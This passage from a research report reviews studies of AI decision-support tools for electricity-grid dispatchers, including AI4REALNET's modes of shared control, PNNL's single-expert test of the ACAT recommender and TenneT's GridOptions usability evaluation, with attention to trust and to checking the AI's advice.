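Amokrane-Ferka also helped to plan a randomised controlled experiment with 80 participants in five conditions, announced in *AI-assistance to decision-makers* (Souchet, Amokrane-Ferka and Burkhardt, 2024). The conditions would vary whether participants had an AI assistant, whether they were told how reliable its proposals were, and whether they had to do a second task at the same time. The researchers planned to measure heart rate, task efficiency, perceived usability, mental workload and trust.

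This design is particularly relevant because it includes reliability information, which would be worth the screen space if people check more carefully when they know that a proposal is doubtful. But the published abstract doesn't mention deliberately wrong proposals, and without some bad proposals, more caution would look like a loss of efficiency. The abstract also doesn't specify whether the participants would be dispatchers or whether the tasks would involve a grid. An even split would put 16 people in each condition, enough to reliably detect only large differences between any two conditions.

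In October 2024 the researchers were still finishing the prototype for preliminary tests, and no results appear to have followed. IRT SystemX's account of the project, *Revolutionizing the supervision and control of critical systems* (September 2025), lists four technology transfers, with RTE and enliteAI among the recipients, but gives no figures from user tests.

### AI4REALNET and three ways to share control

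InteractiveAI became the interface for AI4REALNET, a European research project on electricity grids, railways and air traffic control. INESC TEC, a Portuguese research institute, leads the project, with partners including RTE, TenneT, IRT SystemX and enliteAI. It runs from October 2023 to March 2027 with a budget of about €4 million, according to *AINETUS*, a February 2026 slide deck by Bessa, the project's coordinator.

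Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, define three modes of control. The last column of this table is an inference from their definitions:

| Mode | Role of the AI | Role of the dispatcher | When the dispatcher can catch a bad action |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted full human control | Gathers and combines information and may suggest actions | Carries out every action | Before it happens |
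| Joint decision-making | Observes, decides and acts in parallel with the dispatcher | Does the same, and keeps track of who is doing what | Before it happens if the AI only advises, otherwise perhaps afterwards |
| Full AI-based control | Performs self-contained functions on its own | Directs these functions and steps in after a fault | Mostly afterwards |

In the second mode, the AI might relieve an overload in the north by regrouping a substation while a dispatcher is planning a maintenance outage nearby. Each action may be safe alone but unsafe in combination. Leyli-abadi and colleagues therefore require communication in both directions, so that each side knows what the other is doing and when. They suggest that when the AI and the dispatcher are meant to learn from each other, the AI might only give advice, which the dispatcher can accept, reject or change.

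In the third mode, dispatchers would ideally never need to intervene in the individual functions, which the researchers describe as black boxes. But after a fault, people must be able to take over at the finest level of control, which brings back the out-of-the-loop problem from the 2021 competition.

Leyli-abadi and colleagues place TenneT's GridOptions tool in the first mode. They would consider the more advanced modes only once the tool has proved reliable, robust and explainable. These criteria all concern the software, and it would make sense to also require evidence that dispatchers notice its mistakes, since the later modes give them fewer chances to do so.

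The framework includes ideas that might help with this. Dispatchers could enter their own actions and compare them with the recommendations. The software could flag recommendations it had never made before, or prompt dispatchers to check whether a proposal fits with what they know. It could also show them patterns in their own decisions. In 2025 these were suggested improvements to GridOptions, which did not yet have any of them.

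AI4REALNET's Human Assessment Module estimates a dispatcher's mental performance and stress from an electrocardiogram. These estimates are meant to help set the AI's level of autonomy "in a seamless and implicit way", without interrupting the dispatcher. Dispatchers might welcome that during an emergency. But if the AI takes on more of the work without a clear signal, they could lose track of who is responsible for what, which the joint mode is supposed to prevent.

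### The release as AINETUS

In 2026 the partners began releasing the electricity tools as AINETUS, an open-source project at LF Energy, a foundation for energy software. The name is short for "AI for safety-critical network infrastructures". LF Energy's *AINETUS* lists the project at the "sandbox" stage.

The package combines InteractiveAI with Grid2Op and several learning agents. Dispatchers see a live view of the grid, a timeline of events, notifications about risks, and suggestions they can adopt. Other components estimate uncertainty, explain recommendations and speed up power-flow calculations. One is designed to predict when an agent will fail, continuing the 2021 work on alarms.

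Enlit World's *AI-powered grid assistant goes open source* describes the two electricity use cases behind the package. In one, the assistant helps dispatchers find and manage congestion. The other covers the move from simulation to a real grid, where the assistant must alert the dispatcher if gaps in the data prevent it from working autonomously.

According to Bessa, the partners planned to combine the components on a virtual machine at RTE in April 2026 and to publish new versions in March 2026, September 2026 and March 2027. LF Energy acknowledges that most research on AI for grids neglects human factors and dispatchers' trust. It also promises that dispatchers will be able to "evaluate AI recommendations with confidence", but its page cites no test with dispatchers.

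### The evaluation plan and its results so far

AI4REALNET's plan for such tests, *Evaluation and test protocols* (Deliverable D4.1), provides for two validation campaigns. The plan includes 62 performance indicators and 12 scenarios, according to *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, the project's page on CORDIS, the EU's research website. Some of the indicators are technical, such as how well an AI recovers from a disturbance. The tests with people cover usability and collaboration, and they use InteractiveAI to assess workload, trust and user experience.

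The CORDIS summary doesn't list a separate measure of whether dispatchers understand a recommendation, and it doesn't mention seeded errors. Without them, high trust and a low workload could mean either that the advice is good and easy to check or that dispatchers have stopped checking it.

The project has already built programs that simulate cyberattacks and equipment failures. CORDIS describes them only as a test of the AI's robustness, but they could also produce bad advice under realistic conditions. If one of them corrupted the assistant's data during a session with a dispatcher, some recommendations would probably be wrong in ways the experimenters could verify.

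No results from tests with people on AI4REALNET's own power-grid use cases appear to be public as of early December 2026. The latest official report, which covers the year to 30 September 2025, describes the test protocols but reports no participants or scores. Judging by the titles of the project's publications listed on CORDIS, the only user study about power grids concerns GridOptions. The programme entry for a talk on AINETUS that Sampaio (2026) was due to give in Berlin on 15 September 2026 describes the software's components but mentions no tests with dispatchers.

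## The Pacific Northwest test: an expert who set the recommendations aside

RTE and the AI4REALNET partners have published detailed designs for an assistant, but little evidence of how experienced people respond to its advice. In September 2021, researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government laboratory in Washington State, observed one expert in a realistic control room using a program that recommended remedial actions. The expert ignored many of its recommendations.

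*A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* (Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues, 2022) gives the fullest account of the test. *Operator Insights and Usability Evaluation of Machine Learning Assistance* (Wenskovitch, Anderson and colleagues, 2022), a shorter conference paper, adds details about the participant and the heart measurements.

### What the program recommended

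The program was ACAT, short for AI-Based Contingency Action Tool. A contingency is the loss of a line, transformer or power plant, the kind of failure that the N-1 rule covers. When a simulation shows that one such loss would overload a line or push a voltage out of range, ACAT suggests a preventive remedy:

1. An algorithm compares the current state of the grid with known stable states and works out a sequence of changes that leads to one of them.
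2. A neural network, trained on many simulated grid states, checks whether the sequence would cause new violations.
3. A large monitor in the control room displays the sequence as text.

ACAT uses a neural network for the checking that the winning L2RPN agents did with a simulator, so its check is a learned estimate. ACAT recommended redispatch and load shedding (cutting off customers), whereas the L2RPN agents relied mainly on topology actions.

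*Big Data Analytic for Cascading Failure Analysis* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, 2020) had reported that the underlying method gave accurate predictions and faster, more effective corrective actions on the IEEE 118-bus system, a standard test grid. PNNL used the same grid but added a person to the test. ACAT was still an early prototype, at level 3 of 9 in technical readiness, and its developers had trained it for a single grid with a fixed topology.

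### One engineer, seven scenarios

The participant was a research engineer with a doctorate in power systems who had worked for several utilities and had experience with real-time control-room operation. The researchers settled for one participant because of the pandemic and the time the study required.

The expert attended three part-day sessions. In the first, he learned the grid's layout and practised with the software. He had two consoles, one representing the real grid and the other for trying out actions without consequences. He also had a printed manual, which Anderson, Kincic and colleagues (2022) published as *A Real-Time Operations Manual for the IEEE 118 Bus Transmission Model*.

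The expert solved each of seven scenarios with and without ACAT, and never saw the same scenario twice in one day. He also repeated three of them without ACAT. He was free to follow, change or ignore the recommendations.

### Measuring mental load from heartbeats

The engineer wore a heart monitor throughout. The time between two heartbeats varies slightly, and this heart-rate variability tends to fall when mental load rises. A common measure is the standard deviation of the intervals:

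SDNN = √( Σ (*Iᵢ* − *Ī*)² / (*n* − 1) )

where *Iᵢ* is one interval, *Ī* is the average and *n* is the number of intervals. Intervals of 800, 850, 790 and 860 milliseconds give an SDNN of 35 milliseconds. Intervals of 815, 835, 820 and 830 give only 9, although the average, and so the heart rate, is the same. Real measurements use far more beats. The researchers also compared slow fluctuations in the intervals with fast ones, and took a higher ratio as a sign of more load.

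Averaged over all trials, his variability started at 35 to 50 milliseconds and fell between the third and fifth minutes, slightly earlier with ACAT than without it. Wenskovitch and colleagues suggest that he may have been uncomfortable with the tool and thinking "too critically" about its advice. They add that operators' load might fall if they trusted ACAT enough to accept its recommendations quickly. But a dispatcher's job is to think critically, and reducing load by checking a prototype's advice less would not be worth the risk.

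### Performance with and without ACAT

The researchers scored each solution with two penalties, for which lower is better. The action penalty measures how much the engineer changed the grid by counting switching operations and adding up changes in power-plant output. The system penalty adds up how far equipment remains outside its limits.

This table shows his first attempt without ACAT and his attempt with it. The times appear to be in seconds, and the action penalties are for the console that represented the real grid.

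| Scenario | Condition he met first | Time without / with ACAT | Action penalty without / with ACAT | Higher mental load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E1 (easy): high voltages in the north | Without ACAT | 591 / 0 | 2 / 1 | Too little data |
| E2 (easy): high voltages in the west | Not stated | 462 / 103 | 77 / 296 | With ACAT |
| E3 (easy): overloaded lines in the west | With ACAT | 417 / 630 | 568 / 491 | Mixed |
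| M4 (medium): overload in the south | Without ACAT | 468 / 918 | 369 / 182 | Without ACAT |
| M5 (medium): risk of voltage collapse | With ACAT | 605 / 721 | 448 / 592 | With ACAT |
| M6 (medium): voltage collapse in the west | With ACAT | 289 / 148 | 203 / 370 | With ACAT, on some measures |
| H7 (hard): possible blackout | With ACAT | 560 / 746 | 565 / 876 | With ACAT |

Wenskovitch and colleagues found no significant effect of ACAT on completion time (p = 0.69), but with so few trials, the test could have detected only a very large and consistent effect. Even the direction of the difference depends on one trial. Over all seven scenarios, the expert averaged 485 seconds without ACAT and 467 with it. His time with ACAT in E1 was zero because he entered a solution he remembered from an earlier run. Excluding E1, he averaged 467 seconds without ACAT and 544 with it.

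The order of the trials may also explain much of the difference in mental load. In all four scenarios with a known order and a clear difference, his mental load was higher on the first attempt. He started with the ACAT version in M5, M6 and H7, and with the version without ACAT in M4. The researchers assumed that the training session had dealt with such learning effects, but his completion times continued to fall during the experiment.

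M4 is the best case for ACAT. The engineer's action penalty was half as large with it, and Wenskovitch and colleagues conclude that the tool objectively helped him. Practice may explain part of the reduction, since his penalty was also lower, at 285, in his repeat without ACAT. With ACAT, he also made more checks and took over 15 minutes, while the manual allows 15 minutes in total for correcting the more serious low-voltage problems.

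### The trust questionnaire

After each trial the engineer completed a questionnaire adapted from one that Madsen and Gregor published in 2000. (TenneT later used the same questionnaire with its own dispatchers.) It divides trust into five parts:

- reliability: the system performs consistently
- technical competence: it performs accurately and correctly
- understandability: the user can understand how it works and predict what it will do
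- faith: the user believes that it will perform well even in untested situations
- personal attachment: the user strongly prefers working with it

The first three make up cognitive trust and the last two emotional trust. The engineer rated statements such as "ACAT analyzes CA [contingency analysis] violation problems consistently" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). After trials without ACAT, he rated the operating procedures in the same way.

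The expert's average ratings for ACAT ran from 1.7 to 2.3 across the five parts. He rated the importance of those parts to his trust at 3.0 to 4.0, with personal attachment mattering least. The gap is useful for deciding what to improve, but it doesn't measure how far trust fell short, because agreeing that a program is reliable is different from agreeing that reliability matters.

In five of the seven scenarios, he trusted ACAT less than the procedures on every part, with averages of 1.73 to 2.29 for ACAT and 3.00 to 3.33 for the procedures. (The conference paper inconsistently reports five of six scenarios and then describes two exceptions. The longer paper lists all seven.) In M6, one of the two exceptions, his faith in ACAT and in the procedures was equally low, at 2.00. In the other, M5, he gave ACAT about as much cognitive trust as the procedures. M5 was his first scenario after training,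 and his cognitive trust in ACAT dropped sharply by the next trial, so he seems to have started with an open mind and lost confidence once he had used the tool.

Of the four statements about understanding, he agreed least with "I understand how ACAT will assist me with decisions I have to make", which averaged 1.86. The others averaged 2.43 to 2.57. Wenskovitch and colleagues suggest that he may have distinguished between understanding the tool and seeing how it was useful.

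All of these ratings measure how well he felt he understood ACAT. A direct test would have required him to predict its next recommendation, or to predict a recommendation's effect on the grid before he simulated it.

### Bus numbers and unnecessary load shedding

In the interviews, the engineer explained the low ratings. Interpreting ACAT's advice took him longer than carrying out his own solution, partly because ACAT identified places by bus number, while people in control rooms know substations by name. To act on an instruction to shed load at bus 90, they first have to work out that bus 90 is at the HOLSTO substation.

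The manual lists names beside numbers, so he could look them up, but this takes time and can lead to mistakes. The published manual itself has an instruction to shed load at "KYGERC facility (bus 11)", but KYGERC is bus 116. Bus 11 is a substation called SOUTHB in a different region, so a dispatcher who followed the number would cut off the wrong customers.

The participant was an engineer, and dispatchers would probably have found the numbers even harder than he did. Anderson and colleagues describe operations engineers as thinking in terms of buses and branches, and system operators as thinking in terms of substations and breakers.

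Better labels would not have fixed ACAT's advice. It recommended shedding load too often and increasing generation too seldom, and it never suggested switching a line or starting an idle power plant, both of which are common remedies. Load shedding is the last resort in US control rooms too, according to *Transmission Operator Workflows for Real-Time Reliability Studies* (Anderson, Kincic and colleagues, 2024). ACAT may have left out line switching because it was trained on a fixed topology.

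Wenskovitch and colleagues conclude that more transparency may not be enough to build trust in the tool, and that its performance should improve too. That seems right, because a clear explanation of an unnecessary load-shedding recommendation would mainly help a dispatcher reject it sooner.

### Was he right to ignore it?

The longer paper calls his behaviour "disuse", its term for under-reliance. But the paper also criticises the recommendations he rejected, so he may have been right. The published results don't settle this, because they don't list what ACAT recommended in each trial, whether it would have worked, and what the engineer did with it.

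His behaviour also weakens the performance comparison. If he ignored the advice in many of the trials with ACAT, the comparison is partly between two sets of his own decisions.

The researchers report that the expert resolved every scenario without shedding load, which is some evidence in his favour. *Human-Centric Contingency Analysis Metrics for Evaluating Operator Performance and Trust* (Anderson, Jefferson and colleagues, 2023) also gives scores for an AI recommender working alone. In 83% of scenarios, a person working with the recommender had a lower penalty for changes in output than the recommender alone. This suggests that people found gentler remedies than the AI did. It doesn't show that the AI's remedies failed, since a plan can change output a lot and still solve the problem, or change it very little and not solve it.

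The engineer's own judgement can't be the standard for a correct answer either. In M6, with ACAT available, he found a plan on the practice console that removed every violation. On the other console, he then left out one step, switching a reactor, because he was confident he didn't need it. The violations came back, and the system penalty was 79, worse than the 46 he got without ACAT. He still gave his performance the highest possible rating, as he did in every scenario.

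The manual could have provided an independent standard for judging at least some recommendations. It rules out load shedding (cutting off customers) when a simulated failure would leave a voltage between 90% and 92% of its nominal value. Below 90%, it allows load shedding if the voltage might collapse. A recommendation to shed load at 91% is therefore wrong, while the same recommendation at 80% may be right. Experimenters could include the first as a deliberate error and the second as a control, and see whether people tell them apart.

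H7 would have been particularly useful for such a test. The simulation software could not complete its contingency analysis in that scenario, so the engineer had only the procedures and, in one trial, ACAT. A dispatcher would most want advice in this situation and would have the most trouble checking it. The engineer solved the scenario with ACAT available, and again rated the procedures as much more trustworthy than ACAT.

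### What PNNL did next

The researchers planned a larger study with several engineers, but it doesn't appear to have happened by December 2026. The 2023 paper by Anderson and colleagues refers to "participants", but its abstract doesn't give their number. The paper's percentages (57%, 83% and 85%) match counts out of six or seven, so it probably uses the same seven scenarios.

A larger study would need working dispatchers as well as engineers, since the two may judge the same advice differently. According to Anderson and colleagues, engineers appreciate new technology, while operators are sceptical of it and demand extreme consistency, which would make dispatchers harder to win over. But they also describe operators as regarding customer load as "just a tool" for keeping the grid stable, so dispatchers might object less to load shedding.

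PNNL's later work with dispatchers has focused on training. *Operator Training and Human Factors in the EIOC* (Fallon, 2026) describes simulator exercises with staff from four utilities, in which a trainer rated how well the staff understood the state of the grid. The team has also designed training on AI in which people study examples that a program classified correctly and incorrectly, to learn where it tends to fail. The ACAT participant lacked this kind of knowledge and said he hadn't seen enough of the tool to judge its reliability.

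Fallon also plans to record which displays dispatchers open after an event, and to compare them with an ideal sequence:

content accuracy = *TP* / (*TP* + *FP* + *FN*)

Here *TP* is the number of ideal steps the dispatcher took, *FP* the number of extra steps and *FN* the number of missed ones. A dispatcher who takes three of four ideal steps and one extra step scores 3/5, or 60%. The exercises Fallon describes don't include an AI recommender. If they did, the same records could show whether a dispatcher had opened the displays needed to check a recommendation before accepting it.

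## TenneT's GridOptions tool and its eight senior dispatchers

ACAT showed the engineer at PNNL a remedy as a list of instructions, many of which he set aside. TenneT, the Dutch TSO, designed its GridOptions tool to show dispatchers several plans for the next day side by side, with the line loadings and switching each would involve, and leave the choice to them. *C2 - GridOptions Tool* (Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, 2024) explains how the tool works and how TenneT introduced it. Three of the paper's authors came from Artelys, the company behind one of the leading 2023 competition entries.

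GridOptions is one of the first AI-based decision-support tools in a TSO control room. Leyli-abadi and colleagues call it the first, which may be too strong, since NESO, which runs Great Britain's electricity system, found tools for optimising topology partly developed and in operation at 13 TSOs. The first version of GridOptions covers nine substations in a part of the Dutch 110-kilovolt grid where cheap land has attracted solar parks and the lines have little spare capacity.

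### How GridOptions finds its plans

GridOptions does not use a trained agent. It searches for plans in five stages:

1. A fast, simplified calculation estimates the flows for every permitted topology at every time step of the next day, both with all equipment in service and after each single failure. The failures include the loss of a busbar.
2. A filter keeps topologies that stay within the limits, with a preference for those that do so for many hours in a row.
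3. An optimiser strings these topologies together into plans, each of which specifies the topology for every time step of the day.
4. Another filter groups similar plans and picks a few from each group, usually 20 to 30 in all.
5. TenneT's regular power-flow software recalculates the selected plans in full.

In the third stage, the optimiser looks for the plans with the lowest total cost:

cost of a plan = Σ*ₜ* Σ*ₖ* *wₖ* *cₖ*(*t*)

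Here *cₖ*(*t*) is the cost on objective *k* at time *t*, and *wₖ* is the weight of that objective. The five objectives are low loadings in normal operation, low loadings after a failure, few switching times, few open couplers, and few changes each time the topology switches. The optimiser draws many random sets of weights and finds the lowest-cost plans for each set.

A simple example shows why the weights matter. Suppose that a day has three periods and that these are the highest line loadings after any single failure:

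| Plan | Morning | Midday | Evening | Switching times | Periods with an open coupler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep all couplers closed | 85% | 115% | 90% | 0 | 0 |
| Open one coupler at midday only | 85% | 96% | 90% | 2 | 1 |
| Keep that coupler open all day | 92% | 96% | 94% | 0 | 3 |

Both plans with an open coupler prevent the midday overload. Leaving the loadings aside, suppose each switching time adds 4 penalty points and each period with an open coupler adds 2. Opening the coupler only at midday then gets 10 points, and keeping it open all day gets 6. If an open period adds 5 points instead, the totals are 13 and 15, and the midday plan is better. Neither set of weights is objectively correct, which is a good reason to show dispatchers both plans.

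Engineers call this approach quality-diversity optimisation, because the plans must be both good and different from one another. In GridOptions, they differ in the substations they use and the timing of the switching. Westerbeck and colleagues use the same approach in their topology program, which planners at two European TSOs were testing in May 2026.

The search also has some built-in security rules. No more than three couplers may be open, each busbar must keep at least two lines or transformers after a split, and no single failure may cut off part of the grid. GridOptions would therefore never offer a dispatcher the split that the 2019 competition's scoring formula favoured in the quiet hour.

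### A fixed shortlist

The original idea was to run a new search every evening, with about an hour to finish. The search proved too slow, and Viebahn and colleagues also worried that new plans every day would overload the dispatchers, who must thoroughly understand an unfamiliar plan before they can use it. The first deployment therefore used a fixed shortlist of plans, and each day the software calculated how they would perform under the new forecast. The search ran in the background on past days, and the developers intended to update the list perhaps once a month, after going through new plans with the dispatchers.

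A fixed list makes the dispatcher's job much easier. Each evening, dispatchers decide whether a familiar plan suits the next day's conditions, and they have time to discuss a new plan before anyone needs it. But the best plan for an unusual day may not be on the list. Dispatchers who use the tool this way also rarely have to judge a plan they have never seen, which limits what we can learn from GridOptions about AI assistants in general.

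Viebahn and colleagues report that simple plans often reduce the loading of congested lines by 10–20%. They also report a significant improvement over the plans dispatchers usually consider, but give no figures for this.

### Evidence for and against each plan

Most assistants recommend one action, perhaps with an explanation, and the user accepts or rejects it. Miller argued in a 2023 paper that this works badly. In *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making*, a 2025 master's thesis based on work at TenneT, Koster writes that Miller found people often ignore the explanations or trust the advice blindly. Miller proposed evaluative AI instead, which gives people evidence for and against several options so that they can test their own ideas.

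GridOptions presents this evidence in a table with a row for each plan. For every time step, the table shows the highest loading in normal operation and after a failure, how many substations need changes, and how many couplers are open. Yellow and red cells mark values above a warning threshold. One row shows the result of keeping all couplers closed, which dispatchers prefer when it is safe. They can sort and filter the plans, open detailed tables for individual lines, and view drawings of the substations.

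Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues write in *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool* (2025) that this approach "mitigates issues of over and under-reliance". Leyli-abadi and colleagues make the same claim, as do Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos in *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support* (2026). Viebahn is an author of all three papers, none of which measures over-reliance or under-reliance.

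The claim about under-reliance is plausible, because a dispatcher who dislikes one plan can choose another instead of giving up on the tool. The ACAT engineer had less to choose from when the program recommended cutting off customers.

Over-reliance is harder to prevent. A dispatcher choosing from a table has to compare the plans, but may do so superficially. Someone who sorts them by loading every evening and takes the top row is in effect following a single recommendation. The table also shows only the drawbacks that the software calculates. The first version did not optimise for voltage or dynamic stability (the grid's ability to settle after a disturbance).

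A more serious problem is that all the plans rely on the same forecast. If the forecast shows a power plant producing nothing when it will produce 70 MW, every row in the table is wrong, and comparing the rows won't reveal the error. Koster saw a forecast fail this way at TenneT.

One could test the claim by giving half of the dispatchers the table and the other half only the top-ranked plan, and making that plan bad on some days. TenneT instead set out to evaluate how usable the tool was.

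### The 2025 evaluation

All eight people who used GridOptions at the time, all senior dispatchers, took part. Each had an individual session in the control room, with a questionnaire on trust and acceptance and a cognitive walkthrough. In a walkthrough, the user goes through a task in small steps while the researchers check whether each action is the right one. This walkthrough had 11 steps, and the researchers graded each one as a failure, a success with help, or a success without help.

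Three of the eight dispatchers did a second session, where the researchers recorded them carrying out a few broader tasks in their own way. The researchers chose two because they had done excellently in the walkthrough, so that unfamiliarity with the tool would not affect the results. The third had done less well and served as a check on this choice. Afterwards, all three rated the tool's usability and their workload.

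| Measure | Score (0–100) | Dispatchers |
|---|---|---|
| Task success | 90 | 8 |
| Trust | 69.2 | 8 |
| Usability | 91.7 | 3 |
| Workload (lower is better) | 0.0 | 3 |
| Match with the intended pattern of use | 100 | 3 |
| Consistency between users | 99.3 | 3 |

Nobody failed a step in the walkthrough. Four dispatchers completed everything without help, so the other four's scores must have averaged about 80. Two of those four needed help only with the last tasks, on the substation drawings, and the other two asked for help more often. The score shows that the dispatchers could operate the tool, but not that they would draw the right conclusions from its tables.

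The usability score comes from the System Usability Scale, a standard questionnaire with five positive and five negative statements. Users rate their agreement from 1 to 5, and the usual formula is

score = 2.5 × [Σ(positive rating − 1) + Σ(5 − negative rating)]

The paper reports an average of 91.7 and a standard deviation of 0.5. These figures would fit totals of 37, 37 and 36 before multiplication by 2.5, which would make the three scores 92.5, 92.5 and 90. These are excellent ratings, but two of the three people who gave them were among the best at using the tool. If the other five users had each given it 70, the average for all eight would have been 78. Among the positive statements, the lowest ratings were for how well the tool was integrated.

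The researchers measured workload with the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), in which users rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance. A score of 0.0 with no variation suggests that all three dispatchers gave the most favourable rating on every item.

Because the workload score was zero, a better version of the tool could not score lower. The researchers also did not measure the workload of planning without GridOptions, so the tool may have made the work easier or the tasks may have been easy anyway. The score is also surprising given the developers' earlier warning that dispatchers need to understand each unfamiliar plan thoroughly. Understanding a plan that well would presumably take some mental effort, so the tasks probably did not require it.

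The trust questionnaire was adapted from the one by Madsen and Gregor that PNNL had also used, but its questions were mainly about AI decision-support tools in general and about accepting them for daily use. The dispatchers were unfamiliar with such tools and neutral about relying on them, but positive about their potential. They differed on how much transparency they needed. The average trust score of 69.2 therefore doesn't measure their trust in a particular plan from GridOptions, or show whether that trust was justified.

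### Twenty steps from overview to switches

The evaluation's most detailed evidence about understanding comes from the recordings of the three dispatchers. The researchers analysed these with the Joint Control Framework, a method for mapping how people and machines share a task. It places each perception, decision and action on a timeline and assigns it to one of six levels. From lowest to highest, the levels are physical equipment, specific plans, reusable plans, trade-offs such as safety against efficiency, goals, and the person's overall view of the situation.

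The dispatchers followed this pattern:

| Steps | What the dispatcher does |
|---|---|
| 1–4 | Decides to study congestion for the next day, opens the tool, and chooses the day and the data |
| 5–6 | Looks at the overview for the default plan and identifies the congested hours |
| 7–10 | Opens the detailed table and checks which lines or other elements are overloaded, and by how much |
| 11–12 | Decides that action is necessary and adds the alternative plans to the overview |
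| 13–14 | Compares the plans and identifies the best one |
| 15–18 | Opens the detailed table for that plan and checks the individual loadings |
| 19–20 | Opens the substation drawing and checks the exact switching actions |

This sequence gives a dispatcher a good basis for understanding what a plan does, and the L2RPN agents offered nothing comparable. The first half shows the problem, and the second half shows what the plan would change and which switches it would use. Comparing the plan with the default also partly explains why the plan is on the list, by showing that certain lines would be overloaded without it.

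The dispatchers picked the best plan from the overview in step 14 and only then looked at its individual line loadings. Because they already had a favourite, they may have been looking more for confirmation than for faults. The pattern also has no step in which they question the forecast or test a plan of their own.

The dispatchers sometimes skipped steps 19 and 20 because they already knew the switching actions. Viebahn and colleagues attribute this to experience. It is a sensible shortcut for a familiar plan, but those were the steps at which a dispatcher could have noticed if someone had entered a wrong switch.

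The perfect match with the intended pattern is not very impressive, because all three dispatchers had already done the walkthrough. It probably took them along much the same route, since it also ended with the substation drawings. A recording of someone opening a table is also weak evidence of what they understood. As with ACAT, a better test would have been to ask the dispatchers to predict, for example, which line a plan would load most heavily.

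### No bad plan to catch

The test's main limitation, which Viebahn and colleagues acknowledge, is that it included no situation in which the AI's solution was less than ideal. They suggest testing whether the tool helps people detect and deal with such cases. They also say that a stressful situation might have produced different results, and that the dispatchers made too few mistakes to show how well they could recover from them.

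The evaluation was not independent either. Viebahn led the papers on both the tool's development and its evaluation, although researchers from Linköping University and Fontys University of Applied Sciences also took part in the evaluation paper. The developers had involved dispatchers throughout the design, which is good practice and probably explains some of the high usability, but people may rate a tool more favourably if they helped to shape it. The tasks and questionnaires are available only on request.

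The 20-step pattern could serve as a guide for the missing test. Each planted error should be visible at a particular step:

| Planted error | Where a dispatcher could notice it |
|---|---|
| The results come from an outdated forecast | Steps 3–4 |
| A recommended plan causes an overload late in the day | Steps 13–14 |
| A small overload moves from an overhead line to an underground cable | Steps 17–18 |
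| A familiar plan contains a wrong switch | Steps 19–20 |

The underground cable would be a realistic test of judgement. Koster explains that underground cables cool less well than overhead lines and so tolerate less overload. Dispatchers also sometimes accept a calculated loading of 100–120% after a failure, knowing the risk, so a red cell in the table is not always a reason to reject a plan. The experimenters would have to agree with the dispatchers beforehand on which overloads are unacceptable.

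Eight users are enough for a useful test only if each of them sees several errors. If people catch all *n* planted errors, the highest miss rate that is still compatible with this result at 95% confidence is

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

This gives 31% with one error for each of the eight dispatchers, and about 7% with five errors each, or 40 in total. The 7% figure is optimistic because it treats five decisions by the same person as independent.

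### When the forecast is wrong

Koster's observations give a better idea of how TenneT's dispatchers check information in their daily work. Koster spent the last four hours of one shift and the first four hours of the next in a control room for the 110- and 150-kilovolt grid, observing eight dispatchers and talking to four. Two of the four were regular dispatchers, so this was not the same group as the eight senior dispatchers in the evaluation. Those in the control room explained their thinking aloud when they had time, and Koster took notes and made sketches.

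The dispatchers looked at forecasts often but didn't accept them without checking. Updates came only every one to three hours, the data were often incomplete, and the forecasts didn't show why a problem would occur. Dispatchers therefore compared them with electricity prices, weather radar and maintenance schedules. For example, if they expected low prices to make producers cut back, they might wait for a predicted overload to disappear by itself. They considered this checking necessary because they were responsible for the outcome.

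Koster describes an incident in which the loading of a line rose to 110% although the forecast showed no congestion there. The senior dispatcher started looking for a backup plan, and when the loading reached 120%, alarms confirmed that he had to act. He tested two switching options in the simulation software, but neither was enough, and redispatch would have taken too long. He then tested isolating part of the grid, which relieved the overload but gave up N-1 security. He accepted this as a temporary fix and arranged redispatch with two producers to cover the remaining 50 MW.

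He found the cause only after that. A facility that had declared an output of 0 MW was producing 70 MW. To discover this, he had to compare the declared schedules with live measurements in separate systems.

The dispatcher noticed the wrong forecast because the measurements contradicted it. Someone planning with GridOptions the evening before would not have had those measurements. The tool's plans start from the same kind of forecast, so a plan for that day could have looked safe in every table and still been inadequate. Viebahn and colleagues recognised this weakness in 2024 and proposed checking plans afterwards against real-time data.

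In the incident, the dispatcher tested each of his own switching ideas before using it, which is encouraging. But Koster saw that dispatchers under pressure sometimes watched only the bar charts of line loadings. The careful 20-step routine may work well for planning the next day but be too long for an emergency.

The observations provide much less evidence of how dispatchers treat advice. According to Koster, they consult GridOptions to compare its options with their own judgement, but the thesis describes no case in which a dispatcher accepted or rejected one of the tool's plans. It also covers only one day's work in one control room.

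### A new interface and two expert opinions

GridOptions did not yet let dispatchers change its plans or enter their own. To make this possible, Koster and colleagues designed three ways of working together, depending on how much time is left:

| | Real time | Later the same day | Day ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | Low | Medium | High |
| Aim | One plan, quickly | A series of plans that build on each other | Different plans for different forecasts |
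| Dispatcher's part | Limits the search to a region or a few minutes | Adjusts a plan and asks for a new search | Compares forecasts and looks for plans that suit several of them |

In the prototype, dispatchers can pin a plan to a timeline and see how well it still works each time a new forecast arrives. They can fix the arrangement of one substation and have the software optimise the rest, or test a plan made for one weather forecast against another. In the day-ahead mode, they would start with several forecasts and look for a plan that works under more than one.

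These features could help dispatchers catch some bad plans, such as those that work under only one forecast or get worse with every update. Dispatchers could still miss a wrong declaration, like the 0 MW in Koster's example, if all the forecasts used it. Koster suggests that AI could continuously compare forecasts with live measurements, which would address that problem more directly, at least once the plant had started producing.

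Koster showed the design to two experts in separate one-hour online sessions. One was a researcher and control-room expert at TenneT, and the other was the lead engineer for the optimisation tool. Both liked being able to follow a plan over time, and the engineer compared it to watching rain move across a weather radar. The researcher found the panel for managing optimisation reports confusing and thought it drew attention to something that did not help with decisions.

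The engineer also questioned how much control dispatchers needed, arguing that an optimiser with the right constraints should ideally do the job by itself. Koster disagreed and wanted dispatchers to stay involved in planning. Automatic planning would save them work, but taking part might help them understand why a plan looks the way it does and recognise when it no longer fits.

Neither expert was a working dispatcher. Koster had wanted to include dispatchers, but staff shortages and the demands of their work made it impractical. The thesis recommends revising the design with TenneT's designers and researchers, then testing it with dispatchers in realistic scenarios.

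## Language-model assistants in grid control rooms

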